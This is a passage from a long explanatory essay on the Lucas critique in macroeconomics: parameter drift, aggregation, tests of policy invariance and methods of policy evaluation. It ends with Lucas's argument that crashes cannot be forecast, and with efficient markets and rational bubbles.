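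Cogley was not convinced, because "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?" let only one parameter drift at a time. When price stickiness could change, the central bank's rule could not. Yet the paper's own estimates suggested that the Federal Reserve became much tougher on inflation around 1980. A tougher rule should make bursts of inflation shorter, and a model with a fixed rule can match shorter bursts only by changing something else, such as the way firms set prices. The stickiness parameter could therefore appear to drift even if each firm's chance of resetting its price stayed the same.

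Cogley and Argia Sbordone had tried the reverse, keeping the price-setting parameters constant and letting average inflation drift. They attributed the drift to changes in the Federal Reserve's long-run inflation target. Their model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a flexible statistical model that did not impose Calvo's theory. Their estimates implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other researchers had found in records of individual prices. This is good evidence that one set of parameters can work across the range of American inflation since the 1960s, but it doesn't show that the same set would work at 50 per cent inflation.

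Schorfheide (2008), in a second *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, estimated a similar model separately for three periods. The share of firms unable to reset their price in a given quarter was 0.78 in 1955–69, 0.57 in 1970–79 and 0.79 in 1987–2004. By these estimates, firms waited an average of about fourteen months to reset their price in the two calmer periods and seven months in the 1970s. He then used each set of estimates to simulate an interest rate cut of a quarter of a percentage point. The amount of inflation that came with a given rise in output was much the same in all three periods, within the margin of error.

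Schorfheide's result suggests that a parameter can drift without changing the answer to a policy question, because other parameters move too and partly offset it. The margins of error were wide enough to hide a real difference, however, which weakens this evidence. Auclert, Rigato and colleagues (2022), in *New Pricing Models, Same Old Phillips Curves?*, give a theoretical reason to keep using Calvo's lottery. After small shocks, models in which firms pay a cost to change a price produce nearly the same inflation as the lottery does, provided its frequency is suitably chosen. A frequency that suits 2 per cent inflation may not suit 10 per cent, so the lottery is safer for studying small changes in policy than large ones.

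### One household standing in for millions

Even estimates of people's tastes can change with policy, although tastes seem a safer choice for a structural parameter because a tax cut should not change how much people dislike work. Using American data for 1949–2003, Schorfheide assumed a single representative household and calculated how willing to work it must have been, given wages, taxes, spending and hours. When the tax rate on labour rose by 1 per cent, this willingness rose by about 1 per cent. People's tastes probably don't follow the tax code, so the model must be missing something that shows up as a change in taste.

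One candidate is the representative household. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) built an artificial economy in which households differ in productivity and wealth. Each household works either full hours or not at all, and can protect itself against bad luck only by saving. They set the parameters to match American wages and wealth, simulated the economy, and fitted a model with one representative household to the totals alone. They knew the right answers because they had built the economy.

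Some of the parameters estimated for the representative household were badly wrong. In the artificial economy, the parameter for how strongly a household's desired hours respond to its wage was 0.4, but the estimate for the representative household was between 2.0 and 2.3. When people can only work full hours or not at all, the total response depends on how many of them face a wage close to the lowest they would accept. That number is a feature of the whole population and has little to do with any one person's tastes.

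The parameters of the representative model also change with policy. A cut in the tax on labour raised the employment rate from 60 to about 64 per cent, without any change in people's tastes or in technology. The people who took jobs were less productive than those already working, so output per worker fell by 3 per cent, which appeared in the representative model as a decline in technology. With more people already at work, fewer were close to taking a job, so the estimated response to wages fell too.

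The representative model fitted the simulated data much better than a flexible statistical model did, so its fit did not reveal these problems. It fitted better only because it included random shifts in taste that did not exist in the artificial economy. Its policy predictions were poor. When the government raised the share of tax revenue it paid out to households from 36 to 50 per cent, consumption rose by 3.1 per cent, while the model predicted between 1.8 and 2.0 per cent. Of five policies, the model ranked the labour tax cut as best for welfare, but the increase in payments to households was actually best.

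However, a higher tax on capital hardly changed the estimated parameters, and the model's predictions for that policy were the most accurate. This fits Hurwicz's view, since the same parameters were nearly structural for one tax but not for another. The size of the errors depends on how the artificial economy works, so the results show that such errors can happen, but not how often they do. A later version, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, concluded more cautiously that economists cannot always model the differences between households, but should recognise that the parameters of a highly aggregated model may change with policy.

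### When the model is wrong

Price stickiness and the representative household are two cases of a general problem, which Cogley explained with a thought experiment. Suppose an economist has very long records from before and after a policy change. If her model is correct, her estimates of tastes and technology will be the same in both periods. If it is wrong, she will get whatever values make the model fit best, and these usually differ between the two periods.

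In the taxi licence example, suppose the city raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.9, but buyers don't notice and still expect half of any extra profit to disappear each year, so an extra dollar of profit still raises the price by $1.82. An economist who assumes that buyers understand the new rule will find that only a = 0.5 fits the data. She will conclude that buyers have become much less patient, when her model is wrong about their expectations.

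Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez worked out a similar case with no change in policy. They imagined an economy of young workers and retired people. An economist fits a model of this economy with one household that lives forever. Her estimate of the household's patience then depends on the ages of the population, so she would mistake a baby boom for a change in preferences.

All models simplify, so none can be strictly invariant to policy, as Cogley and Yagihashi (2011) acknowledged in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*. They asked whether a wrong model can still help choose good policies. In their simulated economy, firms pay a cost to change prices, but the central bank's model assumes Calvo's lottery, in which chance decides which firms can change them. The model's parameters shifted when policy changed, yet the policies the bank chose with it still worked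 well. In a separate paper with the same title, Yagihashi (2011) studied a model that misrepresented credit instead. Its parameters shifted a great deal, but this added little to the welfare loss.

These results are consistent with those of Chang and colleagues, because drifting parameters do harm only when they change which policy looks best, as they did with the five tax and spending policies. An economist could check her own model the same way, by simulating a more complicated economy and seeing whether the model still leads her to the right policy, though this covers only the mistakes she has thought of.

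### Should people have expected the new rule?

In the 1980s, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon raised a different objection, that the Lucas critique also applies to the method of Lucas and Sargent. The method assumes that people forecast policy intelligently. But when an economist changes the policy rule in her model, she usually assumes that people had never thought a change possible and now expect the new rule to last forever. People with rational expectations would have known that governments change their rules and acted on that knowledge beforehand. Grossman took up this objection in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*.

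The mistake can be large. Suppose that under the old fare rule, buyers of taxi licences see a one-in-ten chance each year that the city will switch permanently to the new one. An extra dollar of profit then raises a licence's price by $2.08, because the extra profit might last. An economist who thinks buyers expect the old rule forever will infer a discount factor of 1.04, when the true factor is 0.9. A factor of 1.04 would mean that buyers value a dollar next year more than a dollar today. If the chance of a switch is only one in a hundred, she will infer 0.92, which is close to the true factor.

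A modeller can fix the estimate by including the chance of a policy switch in the model. Lucas did something similar with the investment tax credit, where firms knew the odds that Congress would switch it on or off. But those odds are then part of the policy, and to predict what happens when they change, the modeller has to assume another change that people do not expect. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez faced this problem when they modelled people who know that policy drifts. They doubted that the parameters governing the drift were truly structural, but set the doubt aside to avoid an infinite regress.

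Grossman suggested modelling the government's choices too. The model would then predict both the policy and its effects when something changes the government's aims or the limits it faces, such as a war that has to be paid for. This improves forecasts, but a minister comparing two tax systems needs to know the effects of each, whichever one the model predicts the government will choose. For that comparison, it is reasonable to treat the change as a surprise if few people expected it, but not if parliament has debated the reform for years.

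### The dispute over rational expectations

The assumption of rational expectations lets an economist calculate how people will respond to a rule nobody has tried. Critics have long objected that it assumes people know too much. Moll argues that this becomes absurd in the newer models with many different households, which are supposed to fix the problem of the representative household.

In a simple model with one household, next year's interest rate depends on the amount of capital in the economy and on productivity, so the household only has to forecast those. When households differ, the interest rate also depends on how wealth is spread among them, because rich and poor households save differently. A family thinking about a mortgage would have to forecast the wealth of everyone else in the country. Knowing today's interest rate would not be enough, because two economies with the same rate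 today can have different distributions of wealth, and so different rates next year. A computer can need 100,000 numbers to describe the distribution, and mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting problem the "Monster equation". Moll finds it implausible that ordinary families solve a problem that the best computational methods struggle with.

Economists adopted rational expectations partly because the assumption made models easy to compute, but it makes models with many households hard to compute. Most researchers avoid this difficulty with approximations that remove people's uncertainty about future prices, but these are unsuitable for studying events such as financial crises.

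The main defence of rational expectations is that they leave an economist no freedom to choose what people believe. Sargent has pointed out that people can be wrong in infinitely many ways but right in only one. An economist who can pick the mistakes people make can fit almost any data, and she has no reason to expect the same mistakes under a new policy.

Moll wants people in the models to forecast prices directly, using a method that meets three conditions. It must make the model easier to solve, agree with evidence on what people actually expect, and let people's beliefs respond when policy changes. The last condition is there because of the Lucas critique. It rules out taking survey answers given under today's policy and using them unchanged to simulate a different one. Moll considers several theories of how people learn from experience but admits that he does not have a solution.

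The condition is just as hard to meet for simulators that learn behaviour from data. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, trained simulated households to copy the choices of real ones. They list the effect of policy on expectations and behaviour among the reasons such models are hard to build.

Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, shows how much can depend on the choice of theory. People in the model learn sensibly from what they see, but their simplified picture of the economy covers only recent shocks. When incomes rise, they cannot tell how much of the rise will last. If they are too optimistic and spend more, their spending raises incomes further, which seems to confirm their optimism, so the mistake fades slowly.

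Cai used this model to compare two rules for setting interest rates, one of which moves rates more gradually. Cai chose settings under which both rules would stabilise output equally well if people had rational expectations. With the simplified learning, the gradual rule did worse because people mistook a slow response for a weak one. A central bank choosing between the two rules would therefore need to know how people form their expectations, as well as having a good estimate of their tastes. It would also have to assume that people keep the same simplified picture under either rule, although they would have a reason to improve it if their mistakes became more harmful.

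## How much does the critique matter in real data?

Few economists dispute the logic of the Lucas critique, but they disagree about how much people's behaviour has actually changed when policy has changed. Stanley Fischer remarked in 1996 that econometricians routinely "make a bow" to the critique, then claim either that it does not apply to their work or that they have dealt with it. Goutsmedt and colleagues, who quote him, add that some official bodies still use models that fail Lucas's standard. In 2015 the French Treasury had one such model and one DSGE model. If behaviour changes little when policy changes, economists lose little by using models that fail the standard.

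### The super-exogeneity test

The usual test relies on super-exogeneity, a concept that Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard defined in 1983. A policy variable, such as an interest rate, is super-exogenous in an equation for people's behaviour if economists can estimate the equation without modelling the policy variable, and if the equation's parameters stay the same when the policy variable starts to follow a different pattern.

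An economist can test whether the critique matters for an equation for money demand, which relates the money people hold to their incomes, prices and the interest rate. She first fits a separate equation for how the interest rate moves and looks for a date when that equation changes. Then she checks whether the money demand equation changes at the same date. If people had based their holdings on forecasts of the interest rate, a new pattern in the rate should have changed their behaviour too. If the interest rate equation changes and the money demand equation doesn't, the critique seems not to matter for this equation and this change. If neither equation changes, the test doesn't show whether the critique matters.

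A favorable result from a super-exogeneity test covers only changes that have already happened. Engle, Hendry and Richard wrote that super-exogeneity for every possible change "must remain a conjecture until refuted" (quoted in Vansteenberghe, 2026, *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*).

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper, and recorded how each one used it and what evidence it gave. They found virtually no evidence that supported the critique. Their own tests on British money demand produced evidence against it, as did numerous studies of other relationships. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), reached a similar result. Some studies seemed to support the critique, but that support disappeared once the analysis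 discounted models with a questionable specification, so the result depends a good deal on which models one considers questionable.

### Could the tests have missed it?

*Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) offered a different explanation for the missing evidence. Lindé used a real-business-cycle model, an early type of DSGE model in which productivity shocks drive booms and recessions. Because he had built the economy, he knew the critique applied to it and could check whether the test would detect it.

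Mollick's *Lucas Critique* describes a test by Lindé on simulated data in which the monetary policy rule changes unexpectedly halfway through. Lindé estimated the policy rule, a money demand equation and a consumption equation on each half, then tested whether their parameters had changed. The critique was quantitatively important in the simulated economy, but in small samples the test rarely found breaks in both the policy rule and money demand, even under the most favourable conditions possible.

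The spending example from Lucas's paper shows why. When people's pay became noisier, the household's response to an extra dollar fell from 43 to 34 cents. Suppose an economist can estimate this response with a standard error of 9 cents both before and after the change. Her estimate of the 9-cent drop would then have a standard error of about 13 cents, and a standard test would detect the drop only about one time in nine. To detect it four times out of five, she would need roughly sixteen times as much data.

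Lindé's result makes the survey by Ericsson and Irons much less informative, because studies will find little evidence for the critique if their test usually misses it. But Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, doubted that Lindé's model economy was realistic. Models of this type do not reproduce the ups and downs of the real economy well. The central bank in Lindé's model also followed a rule for the quantity of money that is hard to interpret for much of the postwar period, and his two behavioural equations were very simple.

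### The Federal Reserve around 1980

The most studied change of policy is the Federal Reserve's turn against inflation. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether small models used to analyse monetary policy stayed stable through this change. They found a break in the Federal Reserve's policy rule just after the third quarter of 1980. Some of the forward-looking models, in which people act on their expectations, seemed less stable than the backward-looking ones, which use only past values. The backward-looking models also fitted the data better.

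This is awkward for economists who adopted forward-looking models because of the critique, since it means that adding expectations to a model doesn't guarantee stable parameters. It doesn't refute Lucas, because a model that misdescribes how people make decisions can also have unstable parameters, as Cogley's thought experiment showed.

Rudebusch started from the same puzzle. Estimates of the Federal Reserve's rule changed a great deal, while simple equations for output and inflation often seemed to stay the same. He took one pair of rules from Taylor, one from Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler, and one from his own estimates using Estrella and Fuhrer's equation. The responses in the table show how many percentage points the Federal Reserve eventually adds to its interest rate for each extra point of inflation, or for each per cent that output is above normal.

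| Rule | Early period | Later period | Response to inflation | Response to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1960–1979 | 1987–1997 | 0.81, then 1.53 | 0.25, then 0.77 |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 1960–mid-1979 | mid-1979–1996 | 0.86, then 2.62 | 0.34, then 0.83 |
| Estrella and Fuhrer | 1966–September 1980 | October 1980–1996 | 1.46, then 1.88 | 1.03, then 0.46 |

Rudebusch put these rules into artificial economies that were based on American estimates and differed in how much people looked ahead. Each economy ran for thirty years under the early rule and thirty under the later one, which people understood at once. He then fitted a simple backward-looking model to each half and used a Chow test, which checks whether two sets of parameters fit significantly better than one. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination.

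A test of this kind gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. In the forward-looking economies, where the parameters had changed, it typically detected the change only 6 per cent of the time, and at most 16 per cent. When Rudebusch made output about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent.

Rudebusch argued that the test found little because the parameters had hardly moved, although these figures could also be read as support for Lindé. In the economy with a moderate degree of foresight, the coefficients on past inflation added up to between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on the rule. The predicted effects of a shock to inflation, output or interest rates were also much the same under all the rules. He added that similar tests can detect breaks, since they find them in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several forward-looking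 models.

This argument is good when applied to forecasts of the next few quarters, but much weaker when applied to the kind of long-run simulation that Lucas criticised. With Rudebusch's average estimates for that economy, the equation fitted to data from the early Clarida, Galí and Gertler rule implies that inflation will end up 2.6 points higher if output stays 1 per cent above normal permanently. The equation fitted to data from the later rule implies a rise of 0.7 points. Both figures are wrong, because in the economy that produced the data, inflation would keep rising for as long as output stayed above normal. A shift too small for the Chow test to find can therefore change the apparent long-run trade-off by a factor of nearly four.

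Rudebusch also deliberately left out the effect of a lower Federal Reserve inflation target on the constants in the equations. The constants should change, but his simulations had none. In Lucas's own inflation example, the constant changed when people came to expect 6 per cent inflation.

Rudebusch also raised the early responses from 0.81 and 0.86 to 1.1, and increased the later ones by a similar proportion, because his method could not handle an economy in which the central bank raises its interest rate by less than the rise in expected inflation. In such an economy, people who expect higher inflation find borrowing cheaper in real terms and spend more, which can make their expectation come true. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept the weak early response. In their simulations, the change of rule altered the size of the random errors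 in the simple equations as well as the coefficients. Popular stability tests were poor at finding the break because they assume that the errors are equally large in both periods. After allowing for the change in the errors, they found that the critique mattered in both artificial and actual data.

We can therefore learn little about how much the critique matters from the early verdict of "virtually no evidence." The simulations suggest that its effect on short-term forecasts is modest, as Lucas himself expected, and that economists could easily have missed larger effects on long-run policy simulations.

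### Oil, food and the inflation of the 1970s

The Keynesian economists whose models Lucas had attacked questioned whether a change in policy had caused the stagflation of the 1970s. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, they included Alan Blinder, Lawrence Klein and Otto Eckstein. They looked for effects of changes in policy and behaviour, but generally concluded that food and oil prices were mostly to blame. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and more than doubled at the end of the decade.

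Higher oil prices can raise inflation and unemployment together. A bakery that pays more for fuel and flour raises its prices. Its customers, who are also paying more for petrol, buy less bread, so the bakery needs fewer workers. An economist can account for this by adding oil and food prices to the Phillips curve, without assuming that people have changed how they form expectations.

The timing of the oil shocks fits the two great bursts of inflation well. It fits the late 1960s less well, because American inflation rose from about 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent by the end of that decade, before the first oil shock. Both explanations can be right, since an oil shock's effect on later inflation depends partly on whether people expect the central bank to resist that inflation.

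The Keynesian reply weakens the critique as an explanation of the 1970s, but it does not affect the argument about policy simulations. Even if oil had caused all of the decade's inflation, a model that kept expectations fixed would still have mispredicted the effects of a permanent move to higher inflation. Klein accepted that expectations needed more attention. He wanted economists to study empirically how people form them instead of assuming rational expectations.

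### How good policy can flatten the Phillips curve

Since the 1980s, American inflation has seemed to respond less to booms and slumps, and many economists have concluded that the Phillips curve has become flatter. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued in 2020 that successful monetary policy could produce this pattern even if firms set prices just as before.

Suppose every extra per cent of output adds half a point to inflation. If the central bank does nothing, a surge in demand that raises output by 2 per cent also raises inflation by 1 point, and a slump does the reverse. An economist who plots inflation against output will correctly find a slope of one half.

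Now suppose the bank offsets every change in demand. Output stays normal and inflation stays on target, so those years contribute nothing to the slope. The slope then depends only on cost shocks, such as a rise in the price of oil that would add 1 point to inflation. If the bank responds by letting output fall 1 per cent, inflation rises only half a point. The economist sees higher inflation with lower output and finds a slope of minus one half. If the bank also lets through demand swings of 1 per cent that are as common as the cost shocks, the measured slope is zero.

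The true slope is one half throughout. A central bank that took the flat line as the true relationship and stopped offsetting demand would soon find that booms still cause inflation.

Vansteenberghe treats the flattening as a case where the critique is visible in the data, even though the super-exogeneity tests could not detect it. The example supports Lucas's conclusion, but through a different mechanism from his. Firms keep the same pricing rule, while the mix of shocks that reaches output and inflation changes.

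Vansteenberghe points to a related problem with estimates of the policy rule. In the standard New Keynesian model, the simplest DSGE model with sticky prices, the central bank controls inflation partly by threatening to react strongly if it strays. If the threat works, the bank never has to carry it out, so the data don't show how strongly it would have reacted. One set of estimates for the years after 1979 is compatible with a response to inflation either above or below one. The fitted equation for the Federal Reserve's interest rate changed around 1980, but economists cannot be sure that the threat behind it changed in the same way.

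### Small changes that people would not notice

Vansteenberghe finds that over seventy years, economists have made their estimates more credible by estimating narrower quantities. Two methods of policy evaluation similarly restrict the question so that they don't need a complete structural model.

Central banks rarely adopt a new rule. At most meetings, they decide whether to set the interest rate slightly higher or lower than usual. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked when such a decision is small enough for people to regard it as ordinary variation under the existing policy. They separated a decision's direct effect, which occurs while people's beliefs about the policy stay the same, from its expectations effect, which occurs if people start to think the policy has changed. The critique concerns only the expectations effect. A simple statistical model can estimate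 the direct effect from past policy surprises.

To judge whether a plan is modest, Leeper and Zha compared its direct effect with the effects that policy surprises normally have over the same period:

Z = [C(0)e(K) + C(1)e(K−1) + … + C(K−1)e(1)] / √[C(0)² + C(1)² + … + C(K−1)²]

Here e(j) is the planned surprise in month j, measured in standard deviations, and C(s) is the effect of a surprise of one standard deviation s months later. The plan covers K months and is modest if Z is well inside the range from −2 to 2. Suppose the plan covers four months and all the C values are equal. A surprise of one standard deviation in only one month gives a Z of 0.5, but the same surprise in all four months gives a Z of 2, so a persistent change is hard to mistake for chance.

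Leeper and Zha tried this in an artificial economy with two possible policies, under which money grew by about 3 per cent or about 13 per cent a year. People could not see which policy was in force and had to infer it from the growth of money. In one simulation, the central bank added a surprise of two thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. By the end, people thought there was only a 4 per cent chance that the low-growth policy was still in force, and the expectations effect had cancelled almost the whole boost to output. In another simulation, the bank delivered the same total in four months of enormous surprises. People quickly decided that the policy had changed, but they changed their minds when the surprises stopped, and after four years little of the expectations effect was left.

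The size of the difference between the two policies also matters. When money grew by 6.4 per cent under one and 9.4 per cent under the other, which is closer to American experience, even the four years of small surprises did not change people's beliefs.

Leeper and Zha applied the method to decisions the Federal Reserve had faced. In September 1990 its interest rate was 8.2 per cent. A plan to hold it there for four years would have been far from modest, with a Z of −7.1 for output. A plan to raise it to 8.7 per cent in October and 8.95 per cent for the next three months gave a Z of −0.7 for output and −1.5 for prices, so they could use their model to assess it. The results show that modest plans can involve important choices. In the model, the chance of a recession in 1991 was 53 per cent with this tighter policy and 27 per cent with the cuts that the Federal Reserve actually made. The chance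 of keeping inflation below 5.5 per cent in both 1992 and 1993 was 57 per cent with the tighter policy and 36 per cent with the cuts.

The method assumes that people begin with a firm belief in the existing policy, and that the economist can tell policy surprises from the central bank's normal response to the economy. It cannot evaluate a new rule, because a new rule is a lasting change that people are supposed to notice.

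### Combining the effects of several policy shocks

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) found a way to study some new policy rules without a full model. They assumed that people care about the interest rates they expect now and later, whatever the reason for those rates. A family deciding on a mortgage would then respond the same way to a given path of rates whether it came from a new rule or a one-off announcement. An economist can therefore combine the measured effects of several announcements to reproduce the path a new rule would create.

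An invented example with two quarters shows the method. Under the old rule, the central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for every point of inflation, and under the new rule it would raise the rate by 2. An economist wants to know what an oil shock would do under the new rule. She has estimated the first three rows of the table, in percentage points, from past data.

| Event | Rate now | Rate next quarter | Inflation now | Inflation next quarter |
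|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock, old rule | +3.00 | +1.50 | +2.00 | +1.00 |
| Surprise rise now | +1.00 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Rise announced now for next quarter | 0 | +1.00 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Oil shock, new rule | +3.56 | +1.74 | +1.78 | +0.87 |

She adds a times the surprise rise and b times the announced rise to the oil shock, and chooses a and b so that the rate is twice inflation in both quarters:

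3 + a = 2(2 − 0.3a − 0.2b)

1.5 + b = 2(1 − 0.1a − 0.3b)

The solution is a = 0.56 and b = 0.24, which gives the last row. She did not need to know how households and firms make their decisions.

All the announcements have to come at the start. An older method, from Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, uses a new surprise each quarter to keep the interest rate in line with the new rule. This repeats the mistake Lucas described, because people still expect the old rule, and their earlier decisions differ from those they would have made if they had expected the new one.

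McKay and Wolf's assumption about expected interest rates holds in many DSGE models, including some with many different households. It fails when people use policy to learn about the economy, as with Lucas's bakers, whose guesses about prices depend on the policy rule itself. The method also assumes that people understand the new rule at once, and that the effects of policy are proportional to its size and the same in booms and slumps. It therefore suits a comparison of two ways of responding to recessions, but not a change in the inflation target. This means it cannot answer the question behind Lucas's paper, whether permanently higher inflation would lower unemployment.

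A real economy also has far more than two quarters, and an exact answer would require a separate shock for every future date. McKay and Wolf had two shocks, one that moved interest rates briefly and one that moved them gradually. They looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule after a shock to investment. The match was close for several rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not for a rule that keeps the interest rate fixed.

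Estimation error is a further difficulty for both methods. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) compared policies delivered by repeated surprises with policies announced in advance. For each type, they chose the path of interest rates in two ways, either treating the estimated effects of policy as exact, as economists usually do, or accounting for their uncertainty. In simulations based on American data, ignoring the uncertainty typically made losses relative to the best possible choice almost eight times as large with repeated surprises and three times as large with announcements.

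Kitagawa and Martinalli also calculated what the Federal Reserve should have done from the start of 2006, using only data available at the end of 2005. They compared an approach that ignored uncertainty with one that allowed for it. When the Fed acted through repeated surprises, both approaches called for much higher interest rates than the actual ones. But this plan needed large surprises several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that people would have kept being surprised. When the Fed announced its plans instead, the approach that ignored uncertainty recommended a path with a different shape, calling for lower rates instead of higher ones. The approach that allowed for uncertainty recommended higher rates at first and a partial reversal later, with either surprises or announcements.

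## Why did Lucas say that no model will ever forecast a sudden fall in asset values?

Lucas reasoned that investors who trust a forecast of a crash will sell before the crash is due. He argued in 2009 that if a formula gave reliable warning of crises "a week in advance, say", investors would learn of it and prices would fall a week earlier.

Suppose that on a Monday the formula predicts a crash for the following Monday. Shareholders who trust it will want to sell at once, and buyers who trust it won't pay the old price, so the price drops that morning. The crash is as large and sudden as it would have been, but it happens when the prediction is made instead of a week later. If investors could work out the prediction on the Friday before it was made, the price would drop that Friday.

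### How much of the fall comes early

The size of the early fall depends on how likely investors think the crash is. Suppose a share costs 100, and everyone learns that next week it will either fall to 70 or stay at 100. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there is no interest and that investors care only about the average outcome.

If a share has a 95 per cent chance of being worth 70 next week and a 5 per cent chance of being worth 100, it is worth 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 100 = 71.5 today. Most of the fall from 100 comes at once, and only 1.5 is left for next week. If the chance of the fall is 5 per cent, the share is worth 98.5 today, so the price has barely moved and a fall of 28.5 is still possible.

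| Chance of the fall | Price today | Loss if the fall comes | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.5 | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 92.5 | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 85.0 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 75% | 77.5 | 9.7% | 29.0% |
| 95% | 71.5 | 2.1% | 39.9% |

In every row, the chance of a loss times its size equals the chance of a gain times its size. If a 20 per cent fall is 95 per cent likely, the share must have a 5 per cent chance of rising by 380 per cent. A stock market index can't have such lottery-like odds. If the same fall is only 5 per cent likely, a rise of about 1 per cent in all other cases is enough to balance it.

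Real investors also want a return for waiting and taking risks, but this changes little over a week. A return of 8 per cent a year is about 0.15 per cent a week, which is tiny compared with a likely fall of 20 per cent.

### From Samuelson's proof to Fama's hypothesis

Lucas's argument builds on work from the 1960s. By then, researchers had found that changes in share prices look close to random, and wanted to explain why. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, traced one explanation to Louis Bachelier. Bachelier proposed in 1900 that speculation should be a fair game, with an expected profit of zero, but economists ignored him for sixty years.

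Paul Samuelson supplied a proof in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. It is easiest to follow for futures contracts, which fix a price now for delivery later. Suppose the price of a contract today, X(t), is the best forecast of the price on delivery, S, given everything traders know today, Φ(t):

X(t) = E[S | Φ(t)]

Tomorrow's price will be tomorrow's forecast of the same S. If traders could already tell that tomorrow's forecast would be higher on average, today's forecast would be too low. So the average of tomorrow's possible prices must equal today's price:

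E[X(t+1) | Φ(t)] = X(t)

For example, suppose wheat will sell for $6 a bushel after a dry summer and $4 after a wet one, and both are equally likely, so the contract costs $5 now. Next month a weather report will put the chance of a dry summer at either 80 or 20 per cent, and the contract will then cost either $5.60 or $4.40. Traders know that the price will move by 60 cents, but not in which direction.

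Fama's version covers shares, whose owners expect to earn something on average. It compares the actual return, r, with the return that investors expect when the price is in equilibrium:

z(t+1) = r(t+1) − E[r(t+1) | Φ(t)]

In an efficient market, z averages zero whatever traders know at time t, so no trading system based on that knowledge has an expected return above normal. Fama sorted the evidence by the kind of information involved. He saw no important evidence against the efficient-market hypothesis for past prices or other public information, and only limited evidence against it for private information. He also called the hypothesis extreme and did not expect it to be literally true.

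The fair game concerns only the average return. Fama treated the "random walk" as an extra assumption that efficiency doesn't require, although people often describe the theory that way. In a random walk, the whole range of possible returns, including the chance of a crash, is the same every week. In an efficient market, everyone could know that the chance of a 30 per cent crash next week had risen from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, as long as the average gain if there was no crash had risen from 0.3 to 3.3 per cent. Lucas's argument therefore leaves room for models that track the chance of a crash, including those that try to estimate it from option prices.

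### A bubble that everyone expects to burst

A bubble is the part of a price that exceeds the asset's fundamental value, which is what its future income is worth. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed in 1982 that investors with rational expectations could hold an asset while knowing that its price contains a bubble. In their model, the bubble B either survives the next period, with probability π, or collapses to zero. Investors who require a return of r will hold the asset only if the bubble grows fast enough when it survives:

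B(t+1) = (1 + r)B(t) / π

With a required return of zero and a 10 per cent chance of collapse, π is 0.9 and the bubble must grow by 11.1 per cent in each period it survives.

Suppose a share has a fundamental value of 100 and a bubble of 50, so it costs 150. An owner who keeps it for one more period gains 5.56 nine times out of ten and loses 50 one time in ten. On average she breaks even, so she has no reason to sell. The chance that the bubble lasts another fifty periods is about 0.5 per cent, so she can be almost certain it will burst, but she can't tell when. If it lasts ten periods, it will have grown to 143. A collapse would then take 59 per cent off the price, compared with 33 per cent at the start.

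The chance of collapse need not be constant. According to a Reserve Bank of Australia survey, *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, Blanchard and Watson suggested that it could depend on the bubble's age or on how far the price has moved from fundamental value. Whether real booms give this kind of warning is an empirical question. But if the chance of collapse rises to 50 per cent, the bubble has to double whenever it survives, and at 95 per cent it has to grow twentyfold, so a nearly certain crash next period is as implausible here as it was in the table.

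Many economists doubt that fully rational investors would let such a bubble start. If everyone knows that a share will be worth exactly 100 on some final date, nobody will pay more the day before, so nobody will pay more the day before that, and so on back to the present. In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, Tirole (1982) argued that bubbles rely on short-sighted traders.

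In this example, the price is 50 per cent too high even though nobody can predict when it will crash. Lucas concluded from the efficient-market hypothesis both that nobody can predict when a crash will happen and that prices are right. Even if real bubbles work differently, the example shows that the first conclusion does not imply the second.

### What if the forecast is secret, doubtful or vague?

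The formula Lucas describes is public, reliable and precise about the date. A secret formula could keep working for some time, because its owner could sell her shares without telling anyone why.

Her selling would still push the price down a little, and others might learn from that. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) examines how much traders can learn from prices. In its model, traders can pay a cost, c, for information about an asset's return. Those who don't pay see only the price, and when it drops, they can't tell whether informed traders are selling or the supply of the asset has increased.

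If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for information, and there would be none for prices to reveal. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that traders buy information only until it is no longer worth its cost, which leaves prices partly informative. When some traders pay and others don't,

(uncertainty of those who see only the price) / (uncertainty of those who paid) = e^(2ac)

Uncertainty here means the variance of the return, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, traders who see only the price face about 11 per cent more uncertainty than those who paid for the information. If ac is 0.5, they face 2.7 times as much. The price therefore reflects almost all of the information when it is cheap, but expensive information can stay valuable to its owner.

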